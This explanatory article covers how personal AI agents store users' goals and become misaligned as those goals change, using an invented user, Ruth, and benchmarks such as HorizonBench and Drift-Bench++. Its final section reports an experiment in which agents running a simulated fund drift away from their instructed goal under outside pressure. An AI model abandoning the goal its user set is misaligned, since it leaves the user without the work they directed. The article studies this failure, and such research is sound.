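# Keeping personal AI agents aligned as their users' goals change

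## What a personal agent stores about its user, and what staying aligned means

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person over a long period, using stored information about that person. Unlike a chatbot, which responds only when someone types, it also works between conversations, for example by watching a calendar or booking a trip. Information it stored in March affects what it does in October. The agent is aligned with its user when its actions serve the user's current goals. People's goals change, so an agent can become misaligned by continuing to do what used to serve its user well.

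Agents of this kind reached a mass market in the last months of 2026. A year earlier, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, the OpenAI executive Simo had described the aim as assistants that understand a person's goals and pursue them without waiting for a prompt. OpenAI launched dots, which are agents inside ChatGPT, in September 2026. OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot* explains that the user gives the dot a goal and some context, and it can then keep working between conversations, on its own computer and in the apps the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, as announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has more than 100 million paying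 users among more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Neither figure counts the people who use a dot, though the number of paying users is closer to an upper limit.

### Preferences, goals and the links between them

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of a desired future state. A preference is narrower and ranks one option above another. Preferences are weak evidence about goals because quite different goals can lead to the same preference. Someone who picks the cheaper flight may be saving for a house, or may have an employer with a strict travel policy.

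A subsidiary goal is a narrower aim that a person holds because it serves a broader one. An overarching goal is a broad, lasting aim that gives a person reason to hold other goals.

Ruth, an invented user, works in the planning department of an engineering firm. Her agent books the cheapest travel it can find, moves £400 into savings on the first of each month, and accepts evening meetings because the firm's American office is working then. It does these things without asking her each time. Ruth values them only as means to two goals. The evening meetings help her move towards a more senior job, and the savings and cheap travel help her buy a house.

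Molinaro and colleagues connect the layers with two questions. Asking *why* the user wants cheap tickets leads up to the house, and asking *how* the user can buy the house leads down to the tickets and the monthly transfer. The structure need not be a tree, because one activity can serve several aims (a senior salary would also help with the mortgage). An action that advances one aim can also obstruct another.

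Then Ruth has a child, and being present for her family becomes another overarching goal. This affects her three arrangements differently. The evening meetings fall at bedtime, and the cheapest ticket often leaves at dawn or adds a night away. The savings transfer may still be right, since she wants the house at least as much as before, or £400 may be too much with nursery fees to pay. Her booking history contains two years of choices that all reflect her old priorities, so an agent with only that history would have strong evidence for the wrong conclusion. An agent that had recorded the purpose of each arrangement would at least have somewhere to start. It could keep saving for the house, which she still wants, and ask her about the amount.

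According to Molinaro and colleagues, the general difficulty is that a system's evidence (documents, messages, past actions) is about the past, whereas a goal is about something the person has yet to achieve. They also argue that AI systems typically lack information about why a person is doing a task. Their position paper, which is about office work, proposes a structured record of goals but doesn't test one, so it makes a stronger case for what an agent should represent than for how much the representation would help.

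### Where the goals sit

A personal agent consists of a trained model, standing instructions, memory, tools and permissions. A user's goals can be stored in any of these parts, and how much of them the user can see varies greatly from part to part. Together, the stored goals form the agent's goal record. A stale goal is one in this record that the user no longer holds but the agent still acts on.

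The model is the neural network that takes in the situation and produces the next step. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, encode general expectations about people, such as that travellers like low fares. They encode something about Ruth in particular only if somebody has fine-tuned the model for her, which means training it further on her examples or feedback. Ruth cannot read or edit the weights. Diario TI reports in *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones* that dots run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. This improves a general model and does not give Ruth one of her own.

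Standing instructions are text that the user writes once and the system applies to later tasks. ChatGPT has a field for them, called custom instructions. Goals stored this way are the easiest to inspect, since Ruth can read and rewrite every word, but the text stays the same until she changes it. A line such as "book the cheapest fare" has no expiry date and usually no stated reason. Good instructions also have to prevent misreadings. *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, from Tom's Guide, suggests a rule that a budget sets a limit on spending and does not authorise a purchase.

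An agent's memory grows without the user's effort. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations and a list of saved items, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process that picks out what looks useful from the chat history. Where the controls are available, users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, or tell the system that something is out of date. But OpenAI warns that the summary may not include every detail memory can draw on, and that the list of sources beneath an answer may also be incomplete. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To erase a fact entirely, a user has to remove the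 saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any file or connected app that also contains it.

A dot also keeps its own memory, over which users have had less control. At launch, they could not view or edit individual memories, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Disconnecting an app stopped new access to it but did not erase what the dot had already saved from it. Resetting the dot erased all its memories, conversations and scheduled tasks, so a user who did this to remove one outdated line about evening meetings would lose the rest as well.

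Tools are the programs an agent can operate, such as a browser, an email account or a calendar. Dots can use more than 10,000 plugins, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. The way tools are set up can also reflect a user's goals, as with a weekly fare search sorted by price or a recurring task that clears invitations. Diario TI notes that a dot's user must personally complete any transfer between financial accounts, so if Ruth used a dot, her £400 for savings would probably move by a standing order at her bank. She could see and change the order there, but correcting the agent's memory would not change it.

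Permissions determine what the agent may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a setting for this purpose, called Custom Rules, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts. Users can't change some limits. For example, they must confirm every payment through ChatGPT Wallet, the built-in payment service, according to Mediasat. A permission for a connected app may also reach further than a user might expect, because it applies across dots, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to Search Engine Journal.

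When Ruth allows her agent to accept evening invitations without asking, she gives it a standing permission, which she grants once and the agent may use repeatedly. The permission rests on her judgement that her evenings are available for work. She can see and withdraw it, but it is easy to forget because the agent no longer asks. The same judgement may also be stored in her instructions, in memory and in a scheduled task. If she later says in a chat that she wants no more late calls, the system may update one of these and leave the others unchanged.

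### Three ways alignment is lost

A little notation helps to keep the failures apart. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, write a personalised agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule for choosing actions:

π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, p̂ᵤ)

Here aₜ is the action at time t. The outside situation, sₜ, includes the user's request and whatever the tools return, and hₜ is the agent's internal state, such as the memories it has retrieved. The last term, p̂ᵤ, is the agent's estimate of what user u prefers, which it builds from data about the user, acts on, and refines with the data that the action produces. Users state few of their preferences, as Xu and colleagues observe, so systems often infer the rest from behaviour.

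In this notation, the situation and the internal state have a time index, but the user's preferences do not. Repeating the loop therefore looks like refining an estimate of fixed preferences. Ruth's preferences need a time index too, because what she wants before the birth differs from what she wants after it. Alignment can then fail because the estimate was wrong at the start, because her preferences changed, or because the policy π changed.

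One careless remark can give an agent a wrong estimate from the start. Ruth once said "just get the cheap one" about a weekend trip, and her agent stored that as a rule for all travel, including trips her employer pays for. Users can also contribute to such errors by leaving things out. Molinaro and colleagues cite research from 2008 in which people often omitted objectives that they later recognised as important. A wrong entry can last a long time if it happens to give good results. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023), a study of agents that support healthy habits, includes a scenario in which the support suits the user only by accident. Similarly, if Ruth wants direct flights and the cheapest flight is usually direct, she has no reason to complain until the airline changes its timetable.

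A change in the user can make a correct entry wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a man who tells his agent his ideal exercise schedule and later tires of it, but the agent keeps reminding him. They separate three things that can shift: the context, such as the weather or a special event; the user's internal state, such as stress or illness; and the behaviour the user wants from themselves. Strictly, only the third is a goal change. A rail strike or a week of flu may also make Ruth refuse an evening meeting, but neither requires a new goal record. The agent often can't tell from behaviour alone which of the three has shifted. A user who skips her plan may need more help keeping to it, or may have dropped the goal behind it. An agent that guesses wrong will either nag her about something she has given up or stop helping when she wanted help.

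The agent can also change while the user stays the same. Chen and colleagues list faulty reasoning by the agent as a cause of misalignment, but the later changes in their scheme all happen on the user's side. Commercial agents change often. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with one it described as more accurate and more personal, and that paying users could keep the old one for three months. That autumn, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* warned some subscribers that a default setting might now use a different model. A new model can interpret the same instruction differently, for example by including a flight with two changes when the user asks for the "cheapest". Even without an update, agents drift from their original objective during long interactions, according to work that Molinaro and colleagues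 cite.

OpenAI's newer memory system raised "preference adherence" from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to the company's own measurements, reported by Windows Report. If the measure is what its name suggests, the newer system still failed in more than a quarter of cases. The improvement can also harm someone like Ruth, because an agent that follows stored preferences more faithfully will also follow the stale ones more faithfully.

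The right repair depends on the cause. If the agent misread Ruth from the start, the entry was never true, and anything the agent inferred from it is also suspect. If Ruth changed, the old entry is still an accurate record of the past, and the agent only has to stop using it for current decisions. If a new model has begun to misread a correct instruction, the goal record is still right, and editing it may introduce an error.

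### The review cycle

A review is any occasion when the user or the agent checks whether the goal record and the agent's behaviour still fit. A full review has four steps: notice, confirm, adjust and check. First, one of them notices a sign of trouble. Ruth may realise she has missed a third bedtime because of a call, or the agent may detect that she keeps cancelling meetings it accepted. User and agent then confirm what the sign means, since three cancellations could be the result of a bad week. Chen and colleagues propose a conversation for this step, which starts with the support itself (should the agent stop accepting these meetings?) and moves on, where necessary, to the user's reasons and values. The next step is to adjust every place that still reflects the old goal: the instruction, the memory, the scheduled task, the permission and, in rare cases, the model's weights. The last step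 is to check what the agent now does, because Molinaro and colleagues stress that even an accurate and current record cannot guarantee that an agent will follow it. In Ruth's case, that means checking a few weeks later whether the agent has declined the late calls and left the savings alone.

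## How people's goals change

Suppose Ruth cancels the £400 that her agent moves into savings each month for a house deposit. The agent sees the same cancelled transfer whatever her reason. She may have reached her goal by buying the house. She may have dropped the goal because prices have risen beyond what she can afford, or because she has come to like renting. She may have reprioritised, still wanting the house but putting nursery fees first. Or she may have found a better way to save for it, such as an account that pays a bonus to first-time buyers.

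The right response depends on what has changed. If Ruth has bought the house, the agent can stop the transfer and should also ask about the rule on cheap travel, which served the same goal. If she has dropped the house, neither arrangement serves a purpose any more, even though both still work. If her priorities have shifted, a smaller transfer may suit her. If she has found a better account, the agent should change only where the money goes.

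A change to a high-level goal can make many of the lower-level goals that serve it obsolete. Suppose Ruth decides that she no longer wants the senior job. Her agent already accepts evening meetings, keeps Thursdays free for a management course, searches for vacancies every week and drafts monthly updates to a director who might promote her. Her decision can make all four tasks obsolete, and she is unlikely to list them when she mentions it. A change to a lower-level goal need not affect the goals above it. If instead the American office moves its calls to 2 p.m. British time, Ruth no longer needs the evening meetings, but she wants the senior job as much as before.

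One activity can serve several goals, so an agent that deleted everything beneath a dropped goal would delete too much. A subsidiary goal loses its point only when Ruth no longer holds any of the broader goals it serves. If she took the management course partly because she enjoys it, the agent would keep it after she dropped another goal it served. This rule doesn't account for the birth of her child, however. She still wants the senior job, and the evening meetings still serve it, but they interfere too much with another goal that now ranks higher. To catch such conflicts, the agent needs to know which arrangements obstruct a goal as well as which ones serve it.

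### Means, ends and past effort

People seem to change how they pursue a goal more readily than they change the goal itself. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, instrumental goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or achievement. Subsidiary goals belong with the instrumental goals, and overarching goals mostly with the commitments and values. The paper draws on goal systems theory, psychological research on how people connect goals with the actions that serve them. This research has found that people often keep a goal but switch to a different action when circumstances change. So when Ruth starts doing something differently, a sensible first guess is that her means have changed rather than her goal. This remains a guess, because the paper offers only a short survey in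 support of an argument about AI and gives no rates of change for any layer.

People's behaviour can also lag behind a change in their goals. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis that confirms the sunk-cost effect in economic decisions, in which people who have already invested in a failing course of action tend to persist with it even when stopping would be better. Ruth has given two years of evenings to the senior job. She may go on accepting late calls for months after she has stopped caring about the job, and an agent that judged her goals by her attendance would conclude she was as ambitious as ever.

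Acting on a preference can also change it. According to Kanwal and Tran, people who choose between two options tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the other lower, mostly when they had no firm preference to begin with. The agent itself may also change a user's goals. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists such shifts among the possible effects of long use of AI systems.

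### Changes that pass

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Economists often model it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which a person at time t values a course of action as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …), with 0 < β < 1

Here u is the benefit minus the cost at each moment. The factor δ discounts each step of delay, and β applies an extra discount to everything in the future.

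Suppose Ruth wants to get fitter and is deciding on Thursday whether to have her agent book a swim for Monday morning. She values the effort at −6 units, felt on the day, and the benefit at 8, felt the day after. With β = 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ = 1, the swim is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 to her on Thursday, so she books it. On Monday morning the effort is immediate, so only the benefit is discounted. The swim is now worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, so she cancels. She values the effort and the benefit the same both times, and only how far away they are has changed.

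An agent that looked only at a user's cancelled swims would conclude that she had dropped the goal. Her plans for the following week are better evidence, because someone with present bias keeps booking the next swim, while someone who has given up swimming usually stops. Bookings can still mislead, since people also keep making them out of guilt.

Physical states have similar effects. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risk, according to Kanwal and Tran, and scarcity pushes people towards immediate relief. If Ruth tells her agent at eleven at night, after a bad day, that she is finished with her job, the agent has learned how she feels that evening but perhaps little about what she wants from her career. If her goals have changed, she should still want to leave when she is rested, fed and thinking several weeks ahead. Scarcity is a harder case because a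 shortage of money can last for years. An agent that dismissed Ruth's choices during those years as the product of a passing state could ignore what she wants for all that time while it waited for her circumstances to improve.

A preference that depends on context can be mistaken for one that has changed. Ruth may want the cheapest flight when she travels alone and the shortest one when she travels with a baby. If the agent stores only one flight preference for her, she will seem to change her mind from trip to trip. Recording when each preference applies would avoid this.

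### How often everyday preferences move

Earlier studies of life events mostly followed broad personality traits over years, which is of little use to someone designing an assistant. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a study of people for *HorizonBench*, their test of whether AI models keep up with changing preferences. They wanted the test's simulated users to change at a realistic rate.

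Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time they rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale from strong dislike or no importance to strong liking or great importance. Some preferences were concrete, such as food and daily rhythms, and others were about things such as risk, planning or making personal sacrifices to help others. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. Two weeks later they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again. The released data contain 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

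Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of its six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way, and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this test (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). Three points is a large move, enough to take someone from neutral to strongly liking something. The result depends heavily on where one draws the line:

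| Smallest move that counts | Events that changed preferences | Average size of the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 points |

Many one-point moves may be noise, since a person can answer 5 one week and 6 the next without changing her mind. The whole 17.5% can't be attributed to the events either. Li and colleagues left cancelled and delayed events out of the estimate and report no comparison with them, so their figures don't show how much the same ratings would have moved if nothing had happened. Participants also picked preferences they thought the event might affect, which probably makes the rate higher than for randomly chosen preferences. On the other hand, the count leaves out any event after which all six ratings moved.

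Two weeks is also too short to tell a lasting change from a passing enthusiasm. In later surveys, participants continued to rate the preferences tied to earlier events, so the data could show which changes lasted, but the published estimate compares only consecutive surveys.

The sample is also narrow. Nearly all the participants were under 40, four in five were single, and 86.9% worked in data annotation or AI training. The data include only people who completed all seven surveys. Mitchell and colleagues warn that long studies of chatbot users lose participants, and that people who know researchers are recording them may behave differently. Dropout could matter a good deal here, because someone in the middle of an upheaval has good reason to stop filling in surveys.

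Most importantly, the study measures preferences rather than overarching goals, so the 17.5% does not estimate how often people change those goals. Ruth's ratings of spicy food, early mornings and competitive workplaces could all shift while she still wanted the house and the senior job. She could also give up the senior job without changing most of her 52 ratings.

### Values over the years, and what people expect of themselves

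An agent could ask Ruth how long she expects to keep wanting something. Li and colleagues asked participants for similar predictions. In the first survey, participants predicted their own ratings at two-week intervals up to twelve weeks ahead, and they made new predictions in later surveys. These data would allow a direct test of projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones, but Li and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictions were.

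*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) compared how much students expected their personality and values to change with how much they did change. It followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students rated themselves and predicted their later ratings at the start, then rated themselves again at the end. Across all the measures, which for the second group included a short knowledge quiz, they changed more than they had predicted. The average gap was 0.72 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

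The students were also too optimistic. In the first group, those whose personality ratings fell over the year had predicted a rise of 3.62 points on a 100-point scale, but dropped by an average of 12.25. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of 7.73 points and gained 13.07. If Ruth is like them, she will foresee some of the changes she hopes for but overlook the possibility that she will become less conscientious.

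The best-known evidence on change over longer periods comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which compared how much people expected to change in the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing in the last ten. More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 took part, most of them through the website of a French television programme. The younger people expected less change than the older people remembered in personality, in the importance of ten basic values, and in tastes such as favourite music and hobbies. In a smaller experiment with 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier within the week.

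In the same study, older participants both remembered and predicted less change in their values than younger ones did, which fits the idea that basic values settle with age. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that early conditions shape people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. They also cite research in which people give more weight to meaningful relationships as they grow older. Both can be true if people keep much the same values but change how they rank them. That change in ranking is enough to cause trouble for a personal agent. Ruth cared about family and achievement before the birth and still does, but whether she takes a call at bedtime depends on which matters more to her.

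One of the two main objections to the claim that people underestimate how much they will change is that the evidence rests on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wanted data on actual change instead. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly checked this against an American survey that measured the same people's personalities twice, roughly a decade apart. Their measure of agreement, on which a higher figure means less change, was 0.52 between the two American measurements, 0.51 between their own participants' present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between present and predicted ones. Participants therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. But the check covered only personality, and the two groups had filled in different questionnaires.

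The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection, which Berreby reports for Big Think. A person can expect to change and still be right to say, of each particular taste, that it will probably stay the same. Similar reasoning applies to ratings. Suppose Ruth rates the importance of her career at 5 out of 7, and thinks it equally likely that in ten years she will rate it 3 or 7. Her best single guess is 5, so she predicts no change, although she is sure that she will move by two points. If c is her current rating, f her future rating and E the average over what might happen, then

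|E(f) − c| ≤ E|f − c|

The people who predicted gave something like the left-hand side, and the people who remembered gave something like the right-hand side, so their answers can differ without any illusion. The original paper's best answer to Ellenberg is a follow-up in which 1,163 people said only how much they had changed "as a person", or how much they would change. Again, people predicted less change than older people remembered. That question avoids the problem of direction but still relies on memory.

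Molouki and colleagues measured actual change, so faulty memory cannot explain their result. But the inequality still applies to their gap of 0.72, and random error in the ratings would widen that gap because it adds to measured change but not to predicted change. It may be relevant that the one measure that broke the general pattern, a ten-item personality test, was more reliable than the five-item version the students also took. The finding about optimism is more secure, because being unsure how one will change is no reason to expect improvement.

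Research on life satisfaction supports the same distinction, but it bears on Ruth's case only indirectly because life satisfaction is not a goal. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of ratings from 2,390 American adults, collected about nine years apart. They found that 36% of people had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same survey and concluded that people do underestimate how much they will change. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, found a similar difference in their own sample. On a scale from 0 to 10, people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points and had actually changed by 0.97. That gap is small,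 and uncertainty about whether satisfaction would rise or fall could explain some or all of it. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected more improvement than they got, and people in their seventies had expected too much decline.

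## How well agents notice that a goal has changed

People often tell an assistant what has happened to them without saying how it changes what they want. Ruth might write, "The baby's due in March, can you find a nursery near the office?" It doesn't occur to her to add that her evenings will no longer be free for work. An agent that looks up the last thing she said about evenings will find that calls with America are fine, which will be out of date.

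To get this right, the agent has to remember what Ruth wanted, recognise that the baby affects it, and work out what she wants now. According to Li and colleagues, earlier tests could not separate these abilities. Those tests either kept the user's preferences fixed or had the user announce the change, so a wrong answer might mean the model had forgotten something or had failed to update. They designed HorizonBench, a test of AI models, to distinguish these two failures.

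### Six months of invented conversation

Li and colleagues used simulated conversations because real chat logs don't record what a user privately wants at each moment, so nobody could mark a model's answers against them. Their program first sets what a simulated user wants and when that changes, then has a language model write the conversations such a user would have.

Each simulated user has linked preferences, so a change in diet, for example, can also change which restaurants the user likes. The program adds life events over the months. Each event has a 15% chance, a rate based on the human study, of changing two to five linked preferences at once. When preferences change, a short conversation then mentions the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations are consistent with the new preferences and sometimes reveal them. A six-month history averages about 4,300 turns and 163,000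 tokens (the fragments of words that models read), about the length of a 400-page book. The benchmark has 360 simulated users and 4,245 questions, 59% of which concern a preference that has changed.

For each question, the model reads the history and the user's latest message and chooses one of five replies. All five suit the occasion, but each fits a different preference. In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia talks about a break-up in September and likes it when the assistant tells stories. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, her recorded preference in December is step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The correct reply is a three-step plan for the next day, and one of the wrong replies is a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall.

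That story is included because it fits what she used to want. Whenever a user expressed a preference that later changed, one of the four wrong replies is based on the old preference. A model whose mistakes had nothing to do with the old preference would choose that reply in about 25% of its errors. A higher share suggests that the model has retained the old preference and not updated it.

### What the models did

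Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. The average was 26.3%, and random guessing would give 20%. When they answered incorrectly, all 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than the 25% expected by chance. The average was 29.2% of errors and the highest was 37.8%. The difference from chance was statistically significant for 23 models. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

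The pattern is consistent, but the effects are small. Average accuracy was 27.9% on unchanged preferences and 25.1% on changed ones, so the models did badly even when preferences stayed the same. The outdated reply's share of errors also depended on which model had written the conversations. It was 38.2% for OpenAI's o3, 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the questions. The loss of accuracy on changed preferences varied much less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points, so it is firmer evidence that models fail to update.

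The low scores partly result from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the history and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer by picking whichever reply sounded best. If the five had guessed at random and independently, about a third of the candidates would have survived (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Only 9.4% did, so the models must often have worked out the answer from the replies alone.

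The same filter explains how ten models could score below 20%. If a model makes little use of the history and picks the reply that most people would like, it will do worse than random guessing, because the filter has removed the questions where that approach worked for any of the five other models. In the questions that remain, the generally appealing reply is usually wrong. GPT-5, for example, scored 13.5%. When Li and colleagues also admitted questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. A score of 52.8% on the hardest questions therefore doesn't mean that an assistant misunderstands its user half the time.

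### Finding the evidence and drawing the conclusion

A model might fail simply because it loses track of one remark in a 400-page history. Li and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by writing shorter histories in which the question came within two weeks after the user last expressed the preference. Accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, but the gap between unchanged and changed preferences widened to 5.7 points.

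They then took 200 questions about changed preferences and removed almost everything irrelevant from the histories, leaving only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. This reduced the typical history to about 5,300 tokens. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user said what had changed. They tested two of the newest models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots.

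| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, so finding the evidence was not their main difficulty. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon (95% confidence intervals 14.5 to 29.5 and 3 to 19). A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models were not just matching words. They had mostly failed to infer from the event that the preference had changed. This does not explain all the errors, because Astra still got half the questions wrong when the user had said outright what she now wanted.

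Many assistants search the history for passages that resemble the current request instead of reading all of it, which makes a change harder to notice. For example, an invitation to a 7 p.m. call resembles Ruth's old messages about calls much more than her message about a nursery. In Li and colleagues' tests, searching the history this way lowered the accuracy of all five models they tried it on. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

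People could work out most of the right answers when they were shown the relevant messages. For 60 of the questions, Li and colleagues gave three people the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and asked which of five preferences the user now had. The majority picked the intended one 86.7% of the time. But their task was much easier than an agent's would be, because they were given the right conversation and knew which preference to think about. Ruth's agent would have to realise for itself that a message about nurseries is relevant to her evening calls.

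Each change in the test also has only one correct outcome, but the effects of real events are less certain. Some new parents want fewer evening calls, while others want more because their days are now full. In the human study, fewer than one in five events changed people's preferences by the main measure. An agent that rewrote its records after every piece of news would often be wrong, so it should usually check with the user first.

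### Changes in the middle of a task

A change during a task should be easier to notice, since the user often announces it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated customer works through a list of goals that the agent doesn't see, such as unlocking a bank card and then disputing a payment.

Rana and colleagues count the turns from when a customer introduces a new goal to when the agent first acknowledges it, first uses a relevant tool, and completes the goal. If a customer changes goal at turn 10 and the agent acknowledges this at turn 12, uses the right tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, its times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The researchers count the agent as having recovered from the change if it acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human.

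| Share of goal changes recovered | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel (new tasks) | 92.2% | 79.2% | no reliable figure |
| Retail (new tasks) | 88.0% | 91.8% | 53.5% |
| Banking | 79.3% | 58.5% | 57.7% |

The abstract gives 48.6% for Gemini on air travel, but the appendix reports that Rana and colleagues lacked the credits to make that measurement.

Transfers to a human account for nearly all of the shortfall in the lower rates, so those rates don't necessarily mean that agents often missed the change. In banking, for example, Claude recovered from 58.5% of changes and transferred the customer in another 40.1%. Some transfers may hide a missed change, but others were reasonable. In one published transcript, GPT-4o fails to file a dispute, takes up the customer's new question about wire transfer limits, finds that it has no access to that information,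 and passes the customer to a human. Recovery also doesn't mean that the agent achieved the new goal. GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes in the new air travel tasks, but its overall score on those tasks, which gives partial credit, was 59.5%. The results are therefore better evidence of whether agents could handle an announced change than of whether they would notice an unannounced one, and all three models are now old.

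Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, studied goal changes that users don't fully state. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, adapts existing tests of online shopping and customer service. The simulated user starts with a request that is incomplete, mistaken or unclear, and may later want something different. The agent's own question can trigger the change. For instance, if Ruth's agent asked whether she minded a stopover, she might realise she would rather fly direct. The user also has limited patience. Each question uses some of it, a rejected proposal uses more, and once too little is left, the agent has to act on what it knows.

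The benchmark measures staleness by counting failures that would have met the user's earlier goal. Suppose Ruth first wants the cheapest flight, then decides during the conversation that it must be direct. If the agent books the cheapest flight and it has a stopover, the failure is stale. Booking a direct flight on the wrong day would also be a failure, but not a stale one.

| Agent in the shopping test | Staleness (lower is better) | Success after a change |
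|---|---|---|
| Never asks questions | 9.7 | 45.9% |
| Belief Graph, a method for choosing questions | 4.4 | 40.8% |
| Playbook that the agent improves from task to task | 8.1 | 53.3% |

Belief Graph had the lowest staleness of the eleven agents Zhang and colleagues compared, but also the lowest rate of success after a change. An agent can stop pursuing the old goal without discovering the new one, so low staleness alone is weak evidence that it has adapted. In most failures after a change, the agent was not still pursuing the old goal. Speed can also be a misleading measure. When the playbook agent succeeded after a change, it took more than twice as long as the agent that never asked, partly because it spent turns finding out what the user now wanted.

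Zhang and colleagues also analysed 16,596 real sessions over ten weeks on a commercial agent platform, which they do not name. Among the sessions where two judges agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user meant and what they asked for. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores. The figure includes unclear and mistaken requests as well as changes of mind, so it does not measure how often goals changed. The company's policy prevents other researchers from checking the data.

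### Drifting from a goal the user still holds

An agent can make the opposite mistake and abandon a goal that its user still has. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the standing instruction was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. The agent then received news stories and emails with arguments for higher profits, but no instruction to change its goal.

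To measure drift, Arike and colleagues compared the share of the budget that went into suitable investments under pressure, φₑ, with the share when there was no pressure, φ_b:

drift = φ_b − φₑ, or 0 if this is negative

If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift would be 0.2. When the instruction only stated the goal, the four models' drift was between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instruction also stressed that this was the agent's only goal.

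In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Ruth might similarly tell her agent to put saving money first until she has bought the house. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted. The agents were worse at selling the investments they had made for the temporary goal than at choosing suitable new ones. After the house purchase, Ruth's agent might start booking more comfortable flights but never restart the gym membership it had paused to save money.

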